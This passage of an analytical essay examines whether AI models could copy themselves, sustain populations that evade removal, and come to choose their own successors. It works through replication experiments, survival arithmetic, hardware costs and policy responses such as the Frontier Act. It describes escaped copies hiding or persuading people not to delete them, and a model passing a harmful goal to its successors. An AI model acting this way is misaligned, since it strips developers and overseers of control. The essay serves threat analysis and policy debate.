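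If the experiment worked as described, it shows that a system can carry out the technical steps of copying. But there are three reasons to doubt that it shows a system could sustain an uncontrolled population of copies. First, the weights of both models are public, so neither agent had to get past a developer's security. Second, AISI found that much stronger models still had trouble with the later stages in 2025. Third, copies in an experiment don't have to pay for hardware or survive an owner's attempts to remove them, as an uncontrolled population would.

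A follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), points out that earlier evaluations tested parts of the process, while its own test covered the whole. This is an advantage, because high scores on separate steps don't show that a system can combine them. But a complete test can still be easy if each step is easy. The two sets of results are compatible if copying onto a convenient machine is feasible but copying onto a guarded one is much harder.

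### From one copy to an evolving population

If a model copied itself, its developer would lose control of the copying, and the time between generations could fall from months to days. But copying itself once would not be enough for models to evolve without someone choosing which ones to copy.

| Requirement | What it involves | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Copying once | Obtaining the weights and starting them elsewhere | Pan and colleagues report success with open models, while AISI found models weak at starting copies |
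| Persisting | Keeping machines that somebody else may want back | Models struggled in AISI's simplified tests |
| Earning resources | Paying for hardware for as long as the copies run | Models did well at simplified tasks, which is not the same as a steady income |
| Varying heritably | Making altered copies that pass on their alterations | None of RepliBench's four groups covers this |

A line of copies can grow only if each copy leaves more than one successor, on average, before somebody shuts it down. Suppose an attempt at self-copying has four stages and a 60 percent chance of success at each. The chance of completing all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent. If each copy gets five attempts, it leaves an average of 0.65 successors, so the line will die out. With ten attempts, it leaves about 1.3, and the line can grow.

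Even then, a line that starts with one copy has about a 54 percent chance of dying out, because bad luck can end it while it still has few copies. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent. In practice, a cloud company that discovers one copy may find and remove many others, but a successful method of hiding could help every copy at once.

Hardware costs would influence which models survive. Kimi K3 needs about 44 graphics cards to run. If a card rents for 50 cents an hour, each copy costs about $528 a day to run, while a small model on a single card costs $12. Selection would favour smaller models unless the larger ones earned enough to cover the difference, much as equal processing time favoured short programs in Tierra.

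Exact copies do not evolve, however many there are. Copies of an escaped model would vary if the model trained them further, or if they kept different notes and instructions and passed them on. Copies that stayed online longer would then leave more descendants, whether they lasted by doing useful work, hiding or persuading people not to delete them. This route is the most likely to lead to blind selection, but it also has the weakest evidence for its later stages.

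The Frontier Act, an American bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, is broader than the bans that Boudry, Rana and Singh support. It would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Such rules could stop a developer from building or releasing a dangerous system, but they would do little about copies already running on rented machines. Cloud and payment companies would have to find and close the accounts those copies use.

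Developers can also make the first copy harder to obtain. After the July intrusion, OpenAI said it was restricting access to weights further, building more isolated test environments and spending more on monitoring its agents' reasoning. These measures also help protect against human thieves, though an agent under test starts inside the company's systems.

### How much AI research models lead

A developer could keep its weights secure and still stop making the important choices itself. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

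Random errors by the raters can't explain the increase. If they had wrongly credited Claude with one human-led task in ten, February's figure would have been around 10 percent even if Claude had led nothing. A newer rater that gave Claude more credit could explain some of the increase. Outsiders would need to rate a sample from both months by the same standard to find out whether it did.

Transformer reported in July that OpenAI planned to run an automated research "intern" with about eight times the total effective computing power of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In September OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal, though people still set the research priorities.

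Anthropic also compared its models' judgement with its researchers' in choosing the next step in a research session, according to the website gentic.news. The best model's choice beat the human's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. People were still better at deciding which problems matter and when to abandon an approach. Choosing the next step is also a much smaller decision than choosing which checkpoint to build on.

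Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* treats engineering as one of two broad kinds of work needed to build a frontier model. Engineering includes writing code, setting up the computing infrastructure and overseeing training. Models now write much of the code, but the share they write doesn't show how much sooner the next model will be ready.

### Shorter generations and more candidates

Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, and checking that code has become the bottleneck, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for the effect of speeding up part of a process:

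speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Here *p* is the share of the total time that the accelerated part originally took, and *k* is how many times faster that part has become. If AI does half of the work on a new model ten times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times faster, and a four-month generation shrinks to about 2.2 months. If AI does four-fifths of the work ten times faster, the generation shrinks to about 1.1 months. Even if AI did that four-fifths instantly, the generation would still take 0.8 months.

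In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview multiplied their own output about fourfold, gentic.news reports. Extra output doesn't shorten a generation, though, if it has to wait for review. Computing power may also limit the pace. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000, according to leaked comments that Transformer reported. Automated researchers might use scarce chips more efficiently, but they would still need enough of them to train a model.

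OpenAI's generations have become shorter. The average gap between its leading models was about five months from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and has been about two months since. AI help with development may have contributed, but competition and a preference for smaller, more frequent releases could have produced the same pattern.

The breeder's equation gives a rough idea of how much further acceleration could strengthen selection. With a heritability of 0.5 and a constant spread, a developer that picks the best of five candidates every two months moves a trait by about 3.5 standard deviations in a year. A developer with automated researchers that picks the best of a hundred every month would move it by about 15. If the spread shrinks by a fifth each generation, the figures are 2.1 and 5.8. AI-led development could therefore greatly increase selection without anyone stealing a model, if developers had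 the computing power to train and test so many candidates.

More lineages might also become possible, because smaller teams could build competitive models. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. But if these teams all used the same leading model for research, its tendencies and blind spots could spread through their designs, making the lineages less independent.

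### When a model does the choosing

At first a model might only rank candidate systems for a manager to choose from. After a year of good recommendations, the manager might approve them without reading the reports, as the companies do in Hendrycks's story. People would keep the formal right to decide, but the traits that spread would be those the model ranked highly. In Lo and Zhao's calculations of agent-directed adaptation, by contrast, an outside evaluator still picked the winner.

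Such choices would differ from blind selection because a model that understands what a trait does can reject it even if the trait would lead to more copies, or build a rare trait into every successor at once. It can also combine the best parts of several candidates, or give up a high score now for a better design later. Its choices therefore depend on its goals and knowledge, and a formula for copying advantage can't predict them.

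If a model did the choosing, that alone would be no reason to expect a gradual drift towards selfishness. But a model that already had a harmful goal could pass it on in a single generation. Boudry argues that a drive to dominate takes thousands of generations of blind selection. That would not protect people here, because the model would not need selection to build the drive. To prevent the model from passing on the goal, people would have to find it before they handed over the decision.

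Foresight doesn't prevent hitchhiking traits either. A model that chooses successors for their research skill may miss a fault that comes with that skill, particularly if it and the candidates share a base model and so perhaps a blind spot.

Blind selection could also return at the level of whole development programmes. Several AI-run programmes might compete for money and computing power while each plans its successors carefully. If investors keep the fastest-growing programmes and close the others, the AI planners' preferences will spread according to how well they serve growth, even if no planner wanted that outcome. Hendrycks makes the same argument about companies, with managers in the role of the AI systems. This would happen only if investors stopped looking at what the programmes were building, so they could still prevent it by paying attention.

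In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, AI systems build their own successors and computing power determines the pace of progress. Anthropic places itself in a milder scenario, where people still choose the direction. It has called for a verifiable worldwide way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The Frontier Act's suspension power could partly do this within the United States, but only after the government identified an imminent catastrophic risk. If people handed decisions to models gradually, the risk might never look imminent.

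Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, warned in December 2026 against letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. He wants independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. With that access, evaluators could check who picked each checkpoint, whether anyone read the test results first, and how often a person overruled the model's recommendation.
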